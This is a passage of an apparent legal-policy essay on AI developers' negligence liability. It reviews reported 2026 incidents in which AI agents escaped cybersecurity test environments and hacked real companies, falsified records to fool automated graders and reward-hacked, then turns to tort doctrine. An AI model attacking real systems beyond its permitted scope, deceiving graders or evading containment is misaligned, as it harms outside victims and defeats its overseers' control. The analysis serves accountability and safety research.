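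All three incidents happened in test environments run by Irregular, a contractor that builds cybersecurity evaluations. Each model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other and neither had noticed the faulty setting.

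- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. The model's written reasoning eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but the attack continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into its systems.
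- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. This supports the premise that outsiders can't see a missing precaution, and suggests they may not even see the accident. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might not have looked for it.

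The missing precautions were ordinary. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every connection before the tests began, or watching the logs in real time, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It added that its company-wide effort to strengthen security that spring, which moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by contractors.

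Anthropic knew in general that its models needed to be contained, but it did not know that this test environment was open. OpenAI's staff had at least seen alarms about the test that went wrong. Anthropic failed to check the environment, and the contractor's involvement probably made that failure more likely, because two companies shared control of the test and each could assume that the other had closed the connection. The premise that the developer alone controls an unreleased model is too simple for cases like this, although Anthropic still chose the contractor and supplied the model.

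Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and introduced a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to check before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated, confirm that each task is solvable and tell the model plainly what it may not touch. In September it reported a fourth incident. All four happened in evaluations built by the same contractor, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

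### Incidents with less evidence

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident on August 4. During the institute's cybersecurity testing, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, but a careful tester might still have restricted which sites it could reach or stopped it sooner. The model's developer had less control here than in its own tests.

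OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government website, according to the National Law Review. Florida's attorney general says the site contained health information, and cites the incident in asking a court to restrict OpenAI's development of new models. He alleges that OpenAI agents had committed several dozen hacks by September 25, including attempts on the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, without OpenAI's knowledge. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that a nonprofit group has sued separately over the Hugging Face break-in.

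If the attorney general is right, OpenAI's monitoring failed repeatedly, since a company that watched its agents closely would have noticed dozens of intrusions. But these are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and they do not show which precaution would have protected the Australian site. Although the incident is further evidence that agents can reach strangers' systems, it does little to show that carelessness is the reason.

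### Normal accidents

Some accidents may happen even though everyone involved behaved sensibly. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They then reduced the emergency cooling because they believed the reactor had too much water. Together, these small failures destroyed the reactor.

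Perrow thought that such accidents were inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, where the parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, where one event follows another too quickly for anyone to stop and think. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if rare. Adding safety devices may not help, because every device is another part that can interact with the rest.

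The accident at OpenAI had a good deal of the interactive complexity that Perrow described. Thousands of agents were running at once and influenced one another through a channel that nobody had designed for communication. OpenAI had provided the package service partly as a precaution, so that agents could obtain software without direct access to the internet, but the agents used it to get out.

However, the coupling was loose enough to leave time to intervene. Agents first gained forbidden internet access 46 days before they entered Hugging Face, and two weeks passed between the alarm of June 27 and the break-in. Unlike the operators of a damaged reactor, who cannot simply stop its heat, OpenAI faced no physical obstacle to stopping the test. It began shutting the test down on July 20, the day it understood the problem. Complexity may explain why nobody predicted the agents' exact route,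 but not why the test continued after they had taken over an internal service.

Perrow's theory fits Anthropic's incidents even less well. One connection that should have been closed was open, and a check would have revealed it. Perrow distinguished system accidents, which arise from unexpected combinations of failures, from accidents that follow fairly predictably from the failure of one component. He believed the second kind was much more common.

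Developers can still be faulted for choosing a dangerous activity even if, as Perrow's theory holds, it will sometimes cause a disaster however carefully people carry it out. Perrow thought that society should abandon nuclear power because care could not prevent every disaster. A developer that runs thousands of agents on hacking tasks with their safeguards off has chosen a complex system when it could have run a smaller test.

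### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was predictable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in an experiment published in 1975. Participants read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each possible outcome had been. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it more likely than those who did not know the result. They did so even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

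The same bias affects judgements of fault. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, some participants had to decide whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Most thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Other participants received the same information but also learned that the city had skipped the precaution and that a flood had followed. Most of them decided that the city had been negligent.

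Anyone who reads OpenAI's timeline today is in the position of the second group. The notes that agents left in May look ominous because the reader knows what happened in July. At the time they were a few odd files among an enormous number of training runs, and a security team that investigated every odd file would have little time for other work. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three outside investigators calls the attack "an absolutely wild incident". If it surprised someone who studies such risks for a living, it is harder to blame OpenAI's staff for failing to foresee it in May.

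Hindsight bias is a weaker defence of what OpenAI did in June and July. The best protection against the bias is to ask what information people had when they decided, and OpenAI's responders had the alarm of June 27 and the evidence of July 5. They needed only to see that a hacking test was no longer contained, not to foresee that 700 agents would attack a particular company. It is debatable whether they should have stopped the test on June 27, when they had less information. By July 7 they knew of an administrator-level takeover, and the case for stopping was considerably stronger.

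In Anthropic's case, the safety of the whole exercise depended on one setting, internet access. Someone had written in the model's instructions that there was no access, so the question had been considered but the answer had not been verified. The accident may therefore have come from carelessness, even though only 6 of the 141,006 runs went wrong (about 1 in 23,500) and the faulty setting, one of many to check, is easier to single out in hindsight.

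### Misalignment that care would not reveal

A model is misaligned if it tends to pursue aims its developer did not intend. Good-faith testing can miss this, just as it can underestimate what a model can do. This objection is more specific to AI than Perrow's, and it may become more important as models improve.

The OpenAI accident gives this claim some support. During training, the agents sometimes got high scores by cheating or by probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and the training algorithm then made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI learned how much this behaviour had increased only after the accident, when it checked old runs with detection methods it had improved for the purpose. The agents also tried to deceive the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained records that an agent had successfully falsified,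 although always on a small scale. A model that could falsify its records more thoroughly would be much harder to monitor.

But the dangerous intentions in these incidents were visible in the models' reasoning. OpenAI found that its models were very explicit about their deception in their chains of thought, and that they aimed it at automated graders and seldom at human reviewers. A monitor could have read this reasoning as the agents produced it. Before uploading its malicious package, Mythos 5 likewise wrote that doing so on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

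Anthropic now blames motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, but it had already described both tendencies in the documents that accompany its earlier models. By spring 2026 it was also producing new training environments, the sets of tasks on which models practise, faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and found problems in over 10 per cent of the environments in use. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed an automated system's warnings as false alarms. This is fairly direct evidence from the developer itself for the premise about speed. Anthropic deserves some credit for the freeze, which slowed its own work before any of these accidents came to light.

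To test how much such flaws matter, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. The experiment suggests that careful training can prevent some misalignment, so a developer cannot treat every bad tendency as unavoidable. Anthropic does not claim that flawed environments are the only cause.

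Containment can also guard against a tendency nobody has discovered. A properly closed connection would have stopped all of Anthropic's models, whatever they were trying to do. Instructions help too. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents were less than 1 per cent as likely to attack outside infrastructure when given the instructions and software used in its coding product.

This reply will be weaker if models become better at escaping. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which a simple security measure could not have been designed to address. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A future developer might isolate and monitor a model as well as anyone knows how and still lose control of it.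 In each of the well-documented incidents of 2026, however, the developer had left out precautions that it later adopted.

### From small accidents to catastrophic ones

None of these incidents was catastrophic. The known harm consists mostly of stolen credentials, copied data and code, and intrusions that the victims had to investigate and repair. No deaths or injuries were reported.

Carelessness was a significant cause of Anthropic's first three incidents, and probably of OpenAI's as well, but a few accidents at two companies can't show how often carelessness causes accidents. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations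 of the worst cases. Until they do, most of the evidence about causes will come from the companies, which choose what to investigate and publish. Simple mistakes may also be over-represented in that evidence, because they are the easiest to diagnose.

Catastrophic accidents might have different causes from these smaller ones. Developers have now corrected some of the obvious mistakes, so the remaining accidents may be ones that ordinary care does not prevent. But the same mistakes become more dangerous as models improve. An open connection that exposed a few hundred rows of data in 2026 could let a more capable agent reach a power grid. None of these incidents involved stolen weights, so the reason to expect carelessness in theft cases is still the developer's control and incentives, not evidence from past accidents.

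## Whom a developer must protect, and from what losses

A victim must prove both that the developer was careless and that the developer owed her a duty of care. A judge, not a jury, decides whether there was a duty, often before trial. A victim who loses on that question may never see the developer's internal records or present her evidence to a jury.

A developer will usually have a duty to protect strangers as well as customers from death, injury and property damage. Under section 7(a) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm, one of the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of care. Section 7(b) allows courts to make exceptions for whole classes of cases if a principle or policy justifies them.

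A developer that gives an agent access to the internet creates a risk of this kind, so the family in the internal-agent case starts from a strong position. In other cases the developer may be able to argue that someone else's crime caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the plaintiff lost only money.

### When a thief does the harm

In the theft case, the developer will say that it attacked nobody. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime unless the defendant had a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. A developer has no such relationship with an unknown thief or with the strangers the thief kills.

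The closest precedent is a lawsuit over the anthrax letters mailed in the autumn of 2001. Robert Stevens inhaled the bacteria at his office in Boca Raton, Florida, and died. His widow, Maureen Stevens, sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute, claiming that the anthrax had come from one of their laboratories. She alleged that samples had been missing from an Army laboratory as early as 1992, and that security was still inadequate. The government replied that it had no duty to protect a stranger and could not control an unidentified criminal. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the case, found no clear answer in Florida law and put the question to the state's Supreme Court.

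Four of the five justices who took part decided that such a laboratory owes the public a duty. Anstead (2008) wrote for them in *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* that under Florida law, a person whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" must ordinarily act with reasonable care, and that the duty grows with the risk. He also relied on section 302B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the Institute's 1965 summary, under which conduct can be negligent because it exposes other people to a crime. The official commentary applies this to a defendant whose own act created a high and recognisable risk of such a crime.

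The government argued that it had only failed to act, and the law imposes fewer duties on people who do nothing. Anstead disagreed because the defendants had chosen to work with anthrax, and poor security was a careless way of doing that work. He quoted a leading textbook's comparison with a train driver who fails to blow the whistle, an omission that courts treat as careless driving.

The reasoning fits the theft case well. The developer chose to train and store a dangerous model, it knew or should have known that thieves might want the weights, and the people the thieves killed could do nothing to protect themselves.

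However, the ruling covers "ultrahazardous materials", and a court might not put model weights in that category. Unlike anthrax, which can kill anyone who inhales it, weights do nothing until someone runs them, and many models would be of little use to a mass murderer. The victims would therefore need evidence that this model was dangerous, perhaps from the developer's own tests of what it could do. Section 302B itself is not limited to deadly substances. The trial judge's analysis, which Anstead adopted, cited an earlier Florida case in which criminals attacked a British tourist in Miami. Her car's number plate had identified it as a rental, and the court let her sue the rental company. By the same reasoning, a badly guarded model can create a foreseeable opportunity for crime.

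The court ruled only on Maureen Stevens's allegations, so she still had to prove where the anthrax came from and that the laboratory had been careless. Courts in other states don't have to follow the decision. Justice Wells, who dissented, thought a duty to the whole public went too far, and would have limited it to people whom a laboratory should recognise as likely to be injured by contact with the material. Stolen weights could endanger people almost anywhere, so a court that agreed with him might well reject the victims' claim.

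Even where a duty exists, the developer can argue that the thief's crime, rather than its own poor security, was the legal cause of the deaths. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second), if the likelihood of someone else's act is one of the hazards that make the defendant's conduct negligent, that act does not excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime. Weak security is careless because someone might steal the weights, so it would be strange if a theft released the developer from responsibility. But the rule covers only the hazards that made the conduct negligent. If the only foreseeable thief was a competitor who wanted to copy the model's commercial features, the developer could argue that a massacre was a different hazard.

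The reasoning about ordinary sales in comment h to section 19 of the Restatement (Third) favours defendants. A shop that sells kitchen knives, for example, usually can't tell which few buyers will use them to hurt people, and it could remove the risk only by turning away all its other customers too. A developer might compare itself to this shop if a customer misused a public model. The comparison is weak if a thief stole the model's weights, because the developer did not choose to supply the thief, and guarding the weights properly would not have deprived lawful customers of anything. Someone harmed through the use of stolen weights may therefore have a better answer to this argument than someone harmed by a paying customer.

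### What the developer has to foresee

In negligence suits, many state courts consider foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed a duty. Foreseeability also affects whether the defendant's precautions were reasonable and whether the harm was too remote from the carelessness. Each answer depends on how the harm is described.

Suppose the developer in the internal-agent case had asked its agent to reduce the company's electricity bill, and the agent found an old password, used it to enter the grid operator's network and switched off a substation. The developer will say nobody could have predicted that sequence, while the family will say anyone could have predicted that an agent with internet access might damage computers other people depend on. Both descriptions are accurate, so the court has to choose how generally to describe the events.

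Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues that when courts decide whether a developer owes a duty in personal injury cases, they should treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, even if the injury came about in a new way. His hypothetical examples are a hospital's agent that moves a heart patient down the surgery list and a household agent that turns on a stove while the resident is asleep. The change would mainly affect states where judges examine detailed facts before they recognise a duty. Those judges would use broad categories instead, and would leave detailed questions about what the developer could have expected until they consider breach and proximate cause. Abungu would not change the law where it already favours plaintiffs.

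Other scholars share Abungu's view that it should be enough for the type of harm to be foreseeable. He notes that Weil has proposed a similarly broad approach to proximate cause, and that Maarten Herbosch would ask whether a reasonable developer could have foreseen the category of harm. Abungu adds a reason for putting the risk of surprises on developers. They choose to build systems whose workings they cannot follow, because such systems perform better, and they choose to let agents act without supervision. He calls these "abstraction choices" and thinks it would be unfair for a developer to escape liability because of unpredictability it had created.

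The argument about supervision seems stronger than the argument about opaque systems. Nobody yet knows how to build a model that is both fully understandable and as capable as the best current ones, so a developer's only way to avoid opacity may be not to build the model. But a developer can nearly always decide how much an agent may do before a person checks its work.

A more general worry is that the category "physical injury by an autonomous agent" is so wide that foreseeability would no longer exclude anything at the duty stage. The Restatement (Third) goes further and advises courts to leave foreseeability out of the duty decision. A wide duty lets more cases continue, so developers pay more in legal fees, including careful developers who eventually win. Abungu relies on the later stages to exclude outlandish harms, and the family would still have to prove carelessness.

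After the incidents of 2026, some victims may not need his reform. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of agents that left a test and broke into strangers' computers. A developer that now runs similar tests would struggle to call such an intrusion unforeseeable, even if it has never had an accident of its own. The victim of an accident that happened before these accounts were published would need other evidence that the developer should have foreseen it, such as the alarms that OpenAI's staff saw in June.

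The incidents less clearly make a blackout foreseeable, because they injured nobody and a judge might treat stolen passwords and a dead patient as different types of harm. I expect most judges would reject that distinction, since computers control power networks and human hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine in 2015. It is also unsurprising that a long blackout would kill someone who depends on a ventilator. The 2026 incidents are weaker evidence in the theft case, because none of them involved stolen weights. The developer's own security plans might be better evidence, since a company that has planned for theft by hostile states can hardly claim that theft was unforeseeable.

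### Businesses that lose only money

Some foreseeable losses fall outside the duty. The classic English example is *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), in which a virus that infects cattle escaped from the institute. The plaintiffs were auctioneers who sold cattle at the Guildford and Farnham markets, according to The Dairy Site's *FMD outbreak in Surrey 50 years ago set legal precedent* (2007). They owned none of the infected animals but lost the income they would have earned from selling cattle.

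Mr Justice Widgery saw that if the auctioneers could sue, many others could too. Farmers might miss the best time to sell healthy cattle, hauliers would have no animals to carry, dairies might run short of milk and feed merchants would lose customers. The auctioneers' claim failed. The Lloyd's Law Reports summary of *Weller & Co. v. Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1965) describes a risk of direct injury to person or property as essential to the duty of care.

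The California Supreme Court reached a similar result after a much larger accident. From October 2015 to February 2016, about 100,000 tons of natural gas leaked from a storage site near Porter Ranch, a suburb of Los Angeles. Some 15,000 people moved away temporarily. Local businesses, including a martial arts centre, a restaurant and a day care, lost many of their customers and sued the gas company for negligence. None of the named plaintiffs claimed injury or property damage. *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (Cuéllar 2019) held unanimously that the company had no duty to protect them from purely economic loss.

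He accepted that their losses were foreseeable but found it hard to say where liability should stop. The plaintiffs wanted to represent businesses within five miles of the leak, but he saw no good reason to compensate a shop 4.9 miles away and not one 5.1 miles away. Suppliers in other towns and workers who lost wages might sue next. It was also hard to limit how long losses should count, since some owners said that trade would never fully recover while the site remained open.

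Cuéllar also worried that a company that had to pay every business in an evacuated area might withhold information about the danger or press officials to keep the area small. The same concern applies to AI. A developer that discovers its agent inside a power network may be the only one who knows, and the operator might have to disconnect customers to remove the agent. If the developer had to compensate every shop that closed, it would have a reason to delay warning the operator.

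Courts make an exception if the defendant's work was meant to benefit the plaintiff. For example, a California notary who carelessly prepared a will had to compensate the woman who should have inherited under it. People with no connection to an AI developer would rarely qualify. New Jersey has a wider exception. After a railway fire closed an airport terminal for twelve hours, the state's highest court let an airline sue for lost income because the airline belonged to a particularly foreseeable and identifiable group. A factory that depended on one known power line might fit this rule, but the shops of a whole city probably would not. Other courts have mostly declined to follow New Jersey.

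Cuéllar called his rule only the "least-worst" available. He suggested that businesses could insure themselves against lost trade, since each knows roughly how much it might lose, while an insurer could hardly estimate a polluter's liability to everyone. Legislatures can also allow claims that courts won't. California, for example, lets people who earn at least a quarter of their income from activities that use natural resources recover profits lost to an oil spill without proving fault.

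The trial judge had feared that companies would spend too little on safety if they did not pay the full cost of their accidents. Cuéllar replied that the gas company had already spent about $450 million on remedial measures and settled with local authorities for $120 million. Some 50,000 other claimants said that the leak had damaged their property. That reply might not work for an AI accident, because a blackout caused by an AI system could close thousands of businesses while damaging very little property, and the system's developer would operate under much lighter regulation than a Californian gas company.

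### Who recovers after a blackout

The English case *Spartan Steel & Alloys v Martin* (1972) shows how finely courts can distinguish between losses. Contractors carelessly cut off the electricity to a steel factory while metal was in the furnace. The judgment, available on judy.legal, divides the factory's loss into three amounts. The contractors admitted owing £368 for the damaged metal and hardly disputed £400 for the lost profit on it. But they refused to pay £1,767 for four later batches that the factory could not make without power. The Court of Appeal agreed with them because the lost production did not follow from the damage to the metal.

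The table applies the same approach to the internal-agent case. It assumes that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the blackout.

| Loss | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A patient dies when a ventilator stops | The family can recover | Death is physical harm |
| A transformer burns out | The grid operator can recover the repair cost and the income lost because of the damage | The operator's own property was damaged |
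| Food spoils in a shop's freezer | The shopkeeper can recover the value of the food | The food was damaged |
| A shop closes, but nothing spoils | The shopkeeper recovers nothing | The loss is only financial |
| A waiter loses a week's wages | The waiter recovers nothing | The loss is only financial |

A court could still deny compensation for some physical harm caused by a blackout. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court refused to let a man who had fallen on dark stairs sue an electricity company over a citywide blackout. The company's contract for lighting the stairs was with his landlord, not him, and the judges feared unlimited liability. A developer whose AI caused a blackout would have a weaker defense than the electricity company, because it would have interfered with the supply rather than failed to provide it. But a judge worried about the number of potential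 claimants might still treat the two cases alike.

The reason for the power cut may matter too. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease spread again from laboratories in Surrey. The Independent reported that the laboratories' operators, without admitting liability, settled with seven claimants whose animals had been slaughtered. Seven other claimants had healthy animals but lost money because the government restricted livestock movements. Tugendhat (2009) dismissed their claims in *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health*.

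Some of those farmers might have shown physical damage, because animals that they couldn't sell became too fat or too thin. According to Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009), a summary by the firm whose barristers represented one of the laboratories, the judge thought that even this damage was too indirect, because it resulted from the government's restrictions rather than from infection. A developer could use the same argument if the operator had deliberately switched off the grid to stop the agent. An English court might then reject the shopkeeper's claim, even though her food had spoiled. An American court would not have to follow that decision, and it could regard a shutdown as the natural result of letting an agent into the grid.

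### Lost data and the cost of cleaning up

An AI agent can do expensive harm to a computer without causing physical damage. It might delete a company's records, copy them, or leave the company unsure what the agent did. Whether these losses count as property damage will decide many claims, because these are the losses the 2026 incidents caused.

The victim's strongest claim is for deleted data, because she has lost something valuable. The developer will reply that the disk still works and that information is not tangible property. American courts have disagreed about a similar question in disputes over insurance policies that cover "physical" damage. The English test is probably harder to satisfy. Old Square Chambers explain that in the 2007 livestock case, physical damage generally meant tangible harm to the fabric of the property. The judge refused to recognise a further category of loss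 "analogous to physical damage".

Copied data is a weaker case because the owner still has the original. A claim for clean-up costs alone is weaker still. If an agent burns out a transformer, the operator can probably recover the cost of finding out why as part of the claim for the damage. But if the agent only looked around, the operator may still have to pay engineers to spend weeks checking every machine and replacing every password. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly enters someone's database and causes no tangible harm or data loss, but forces the owner to spend heavily on understanding the threat. He concludes that tort law currently gives the owner no remedy, although the intrusion might be a crime if a person did it.

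In *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent thousands of unwanted emails to Intel's staff. The California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim for trespass because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor impaired them. The money and working time Intel spent dealing with the messages were not enough. An AI agent that overloaded or crashed a server would be easier to sue over, because it would have impaired the machine.

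The law here could still change. In a footnote to the gas leak decision, Cuéllar left open whether the problem of drawing lines is the same "in cyberspace". He mentioned *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), in which Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue their employer for financial losses after criminals stole their personal data from its computers. The employer had required its staff to hand over the data, whereas a developer usually has no relationship with a company that its agent attacks. But a company whose computers an agent has entered is easy to identify and is not one of an endless series of people who lost trade. The main reason for refusing to compensate the shops near Porter Ranch therefore applies less strongly to the company's clean-up costs.

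### The remedial black hole

Ramakrishnan calls it a "remedial black hole" when almost everyone would think a victim deserves compensation but she can't get it under negligence law. Suppose a developer carelessly fails to test a model for a tendency to commit fraud. A user then tells the model to keep an online business profitable, and it does so by defrauding a stranger. If a person had committed the fraud, the victim could sue him for deceit. But her claim against the developer is for negligence, which generally doesn't cover purely financial losses.

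Under the usual rule, the developer's position is like that of the accountants in *Ultramares v. Touche* (New York, 1931). The accountants carelessly approved a client's accounts, and a lender relied on them and lost money. The court held that the accountants had no general duty to lenders with whom they had no special relationship. Ramakrishnan finds the comparison absurd. He imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts giving market tips that sound intelligent. Nobody would let a person who followed the tips sue the trader. He thinks a developer that loses control of a fraudulent model should be treated differently, but current doctrine doesn't distinguish the developer from the trader.

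The same gap exists for some other harms. A shop might use a "detention bot" that locks the doors when it suspects a customer of stealing. If it detains an innocent shopper because the developer tested it badly, she may have no claim against the developer, since false imprisonment generally requires intent. A child traumatised by a chatbot's sexual messages may also have no claim, because negligence law compensates purely emotional harm only in limited circumstances. These examples involve models that customers use, but an internal agent that defrauded strangers to pay for more computing power would create the same problem.

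A general duty to avoid causing any financial or emotional loss would fix this, but Ramakrishnan thinks it would cover far too much. A developer might have to compensate users who grieve when it retires their favourite model. Even a general duty not to enable fraud would be too broad, since someone who teaches a teenager to program could be liable if the teenager later used the skill to cheat people.

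He proposes a narrower duty, under which developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things that would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human did them. For false imprisonment, he thinks courts could recognise an ordinary duty of care, as a few have considered doing. For unauthorised access, they could borrow from computer crime law, so that the database owner could recover the cost of investigating an intrusion. In every case the victim would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

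Ramakrishnan offers several grounds for the new duty:

- Developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have regulated them less as a result. He concedes that this is not a standard argument from reliance, because few victims could show that they had relied on the promises themselves.
- Judges have created new torts before when the law no longer matched ordinary ideas of right and wrong, as they did for invasions of privacy.
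- Courts are more willing to compensate financial loss when one side depends heavily on the other's care, and a person deceived by a model depends on how carefully someone built and tested it.
- The developer made the agent and its tendencies, which connects it more closely to the fraud than an employer is to a dishonest employee. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let fraud victims sue a bank for carelessly supervising an employee, even though a dissenting judge objected that their loss was purely economic.

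The promises and the victim's dependence are most persuasive as grounds when the public uses the model. For an accident outside product use, the last ground matters most. Ramakrishnan usually describes a duty not to "release" dangerous agents, so a court would have to extend it to agents that a developer runs internally or allows to escape. That seems a small step, because the developer made those agents too and has more control over them.

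Some judges will think even the original proposal requires too much of them, because courts would have to decide, one wrong at a time, which parts of criminal law and other torts to borrow. For example, liability for publishing someone's private facts currently requires at least recklessness, so a duty of care would make developers liable for negligence where a human publisher is not. Ramakrishnan supports the duty there anyway, while admitting that it could be expensive for developers. The courts in *Hamidi* and the gas leak litigation declined to take similar steps, and Cuéllar thought a legislature was better able to weigh the competing interests.

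The fear of endless claims is less convincing here, because courts could compensate fraud victims, whom the model deceived, and database owners, whose computers it entered, while still refusing everyone who lost money indirectly. The same limit means the proposal would do little for the shopkeepers in the internal-agent case. The grid operator might recover its clean-up costs, but a shop that merely closed during the blackout would probably still get nothing, because the agent did not deceive the shopkeepers or enter their computers.

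## What reasonable care requires and how a victim proves its absence

A developer that owes a duty of care pays nothing if it took reasonable care. In the internal-agent case, the developer asked its agent to reduce the company's electricity bill, and the agent used an old password to enter the grid operator's network and switch off a substation. If the judge accepts that the developer owed a duty to the patient who died, the family must still show what a reasonable developer would have done differently and prove that this developer didn't do it. They must also prove that the omission caused the death, which can be difficult.

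### The Hand formula

American lawyers often describe reasonable care with a formula that Learned Hand (1947), a federal appeals judge, set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* Omitting a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (L), or B < P × L. The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours without a good excuse. Hand decided that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, because crews were constantly moving barges around the crowded wartime harbour.

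Few precautions remove a risk completely, so lawyers usually compare the burden of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) lists the same considerations: the likelihood of harm, its possible severity, and the burden of the precaution. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, applies this comparison to AI in the ordinary way, so a developer must take more care as the possible damage grows.

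Suppose that isolating a test system costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion accident from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Isolation then prevents $90 million of expected harm (1.8 per cent of $5 billion), so a developer that skips it is careless. But if isolation cuts the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, it prevents $5 million of expected harm, and the developer may reasonably do without it.

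| Loss from the accident | Reduction in its probability | Expected harm prevented | Is it careless to save the $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1.8 percentage points | $90 million | Yes |
| $5 billion | 0.4 percentage points | $20 million | Evenly balanced |
| $5 billion | 0.1 percentage points | $5 million | No |
| $50 billion | 0.1 percentage points | $50 million | Yes |

With a $5 billion accident, whether reasonable care requires isolation depends on whether it reduces the risk by more or less than 0.4 percentage points. Nobody can measure that, because no AI accident of this size has happened. An insurer can estimate how often barges break loose because many have. An engineer might be sure that isolation helps without knowing which row of the table is right, so two honest experts could reach opposite conclusions. An error about the size of the loss also matters as much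 as an error about its probability.

For this reason, the family should look for cheap precautions that the developer left out. Finding and cancelling the old password might have cost $10,000 in staff time. If the blackout cost $5 billion, skipping that work was careless if the work would have cut the chance of a blackout by more than 1 in 500,000. The family doesn't need a good estimate of the reduction to argue that it was larger than that. They would have much more trouble arguing that the developer should have spent $200 million on a new monitoring system.

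A developer that takes some precautions may still be careless if it skips more expensive ones that would be worth their cost. In an example about insolvent defendants, Ramakrishnan imagines an accident that would cost $200 billion. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and lowers the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A better one costs $50 million and lowers it to 0.5 per cent, and the best costs $200 million and lowers it to 0.1 per cent. The basic programme prevents $2 billion of expected harm for $10 million. Moving to the second would prevent another $1 billion for an extra $40 million, and moving to the third would prevent $800 million more for an extra $150 million. Each step prevents more expected harm than it costs, so on these figures only the best programme is reasonable.

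Some precautions have drawbacks besides expense. An oversensitive monitor will interrupt harmless work until staff ignore it, while a less sensitive one may miss a break-in. Herbosch discusses the same choice in software that looks for tumours in medical scans, where missing a tumour is usually worse than a false alarm, but too many false alarms make the software useless. A good many false alarms are justified when an agent can reach other people's networks. Precautions can also delay useful research, and Ramakrishnan sees an advantage in negligence because courts can consider a model's benefits to people other than its developer. Those benefits are few when an agent's work is to reduce the developer's own electricity bill.

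Jurors seldom do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is more useful to judges and lawyers for seeing which facts are in dispute.

### Custom, promises and professional standards

Because the numbers are uncertain, both sides will compare the developer with other companies. If its competitors routinely cancel old passwords before they start an agent, the developer can hardly argue that doing so was impractical. If none do, it will argue that it behaved like everyone else.

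Hand (1932) rejected a defence of this kind in *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 a gale off New Jersey sank coal barges that two tugs were towing. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the captains had not heard the storm warnings. Only one tug company supplied its crews with radios, but Hand held that the tugs' owner should have done so too, because a suitable set was cheap and fairly reliable. He thought that common practice is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must decide in the end what care requires.

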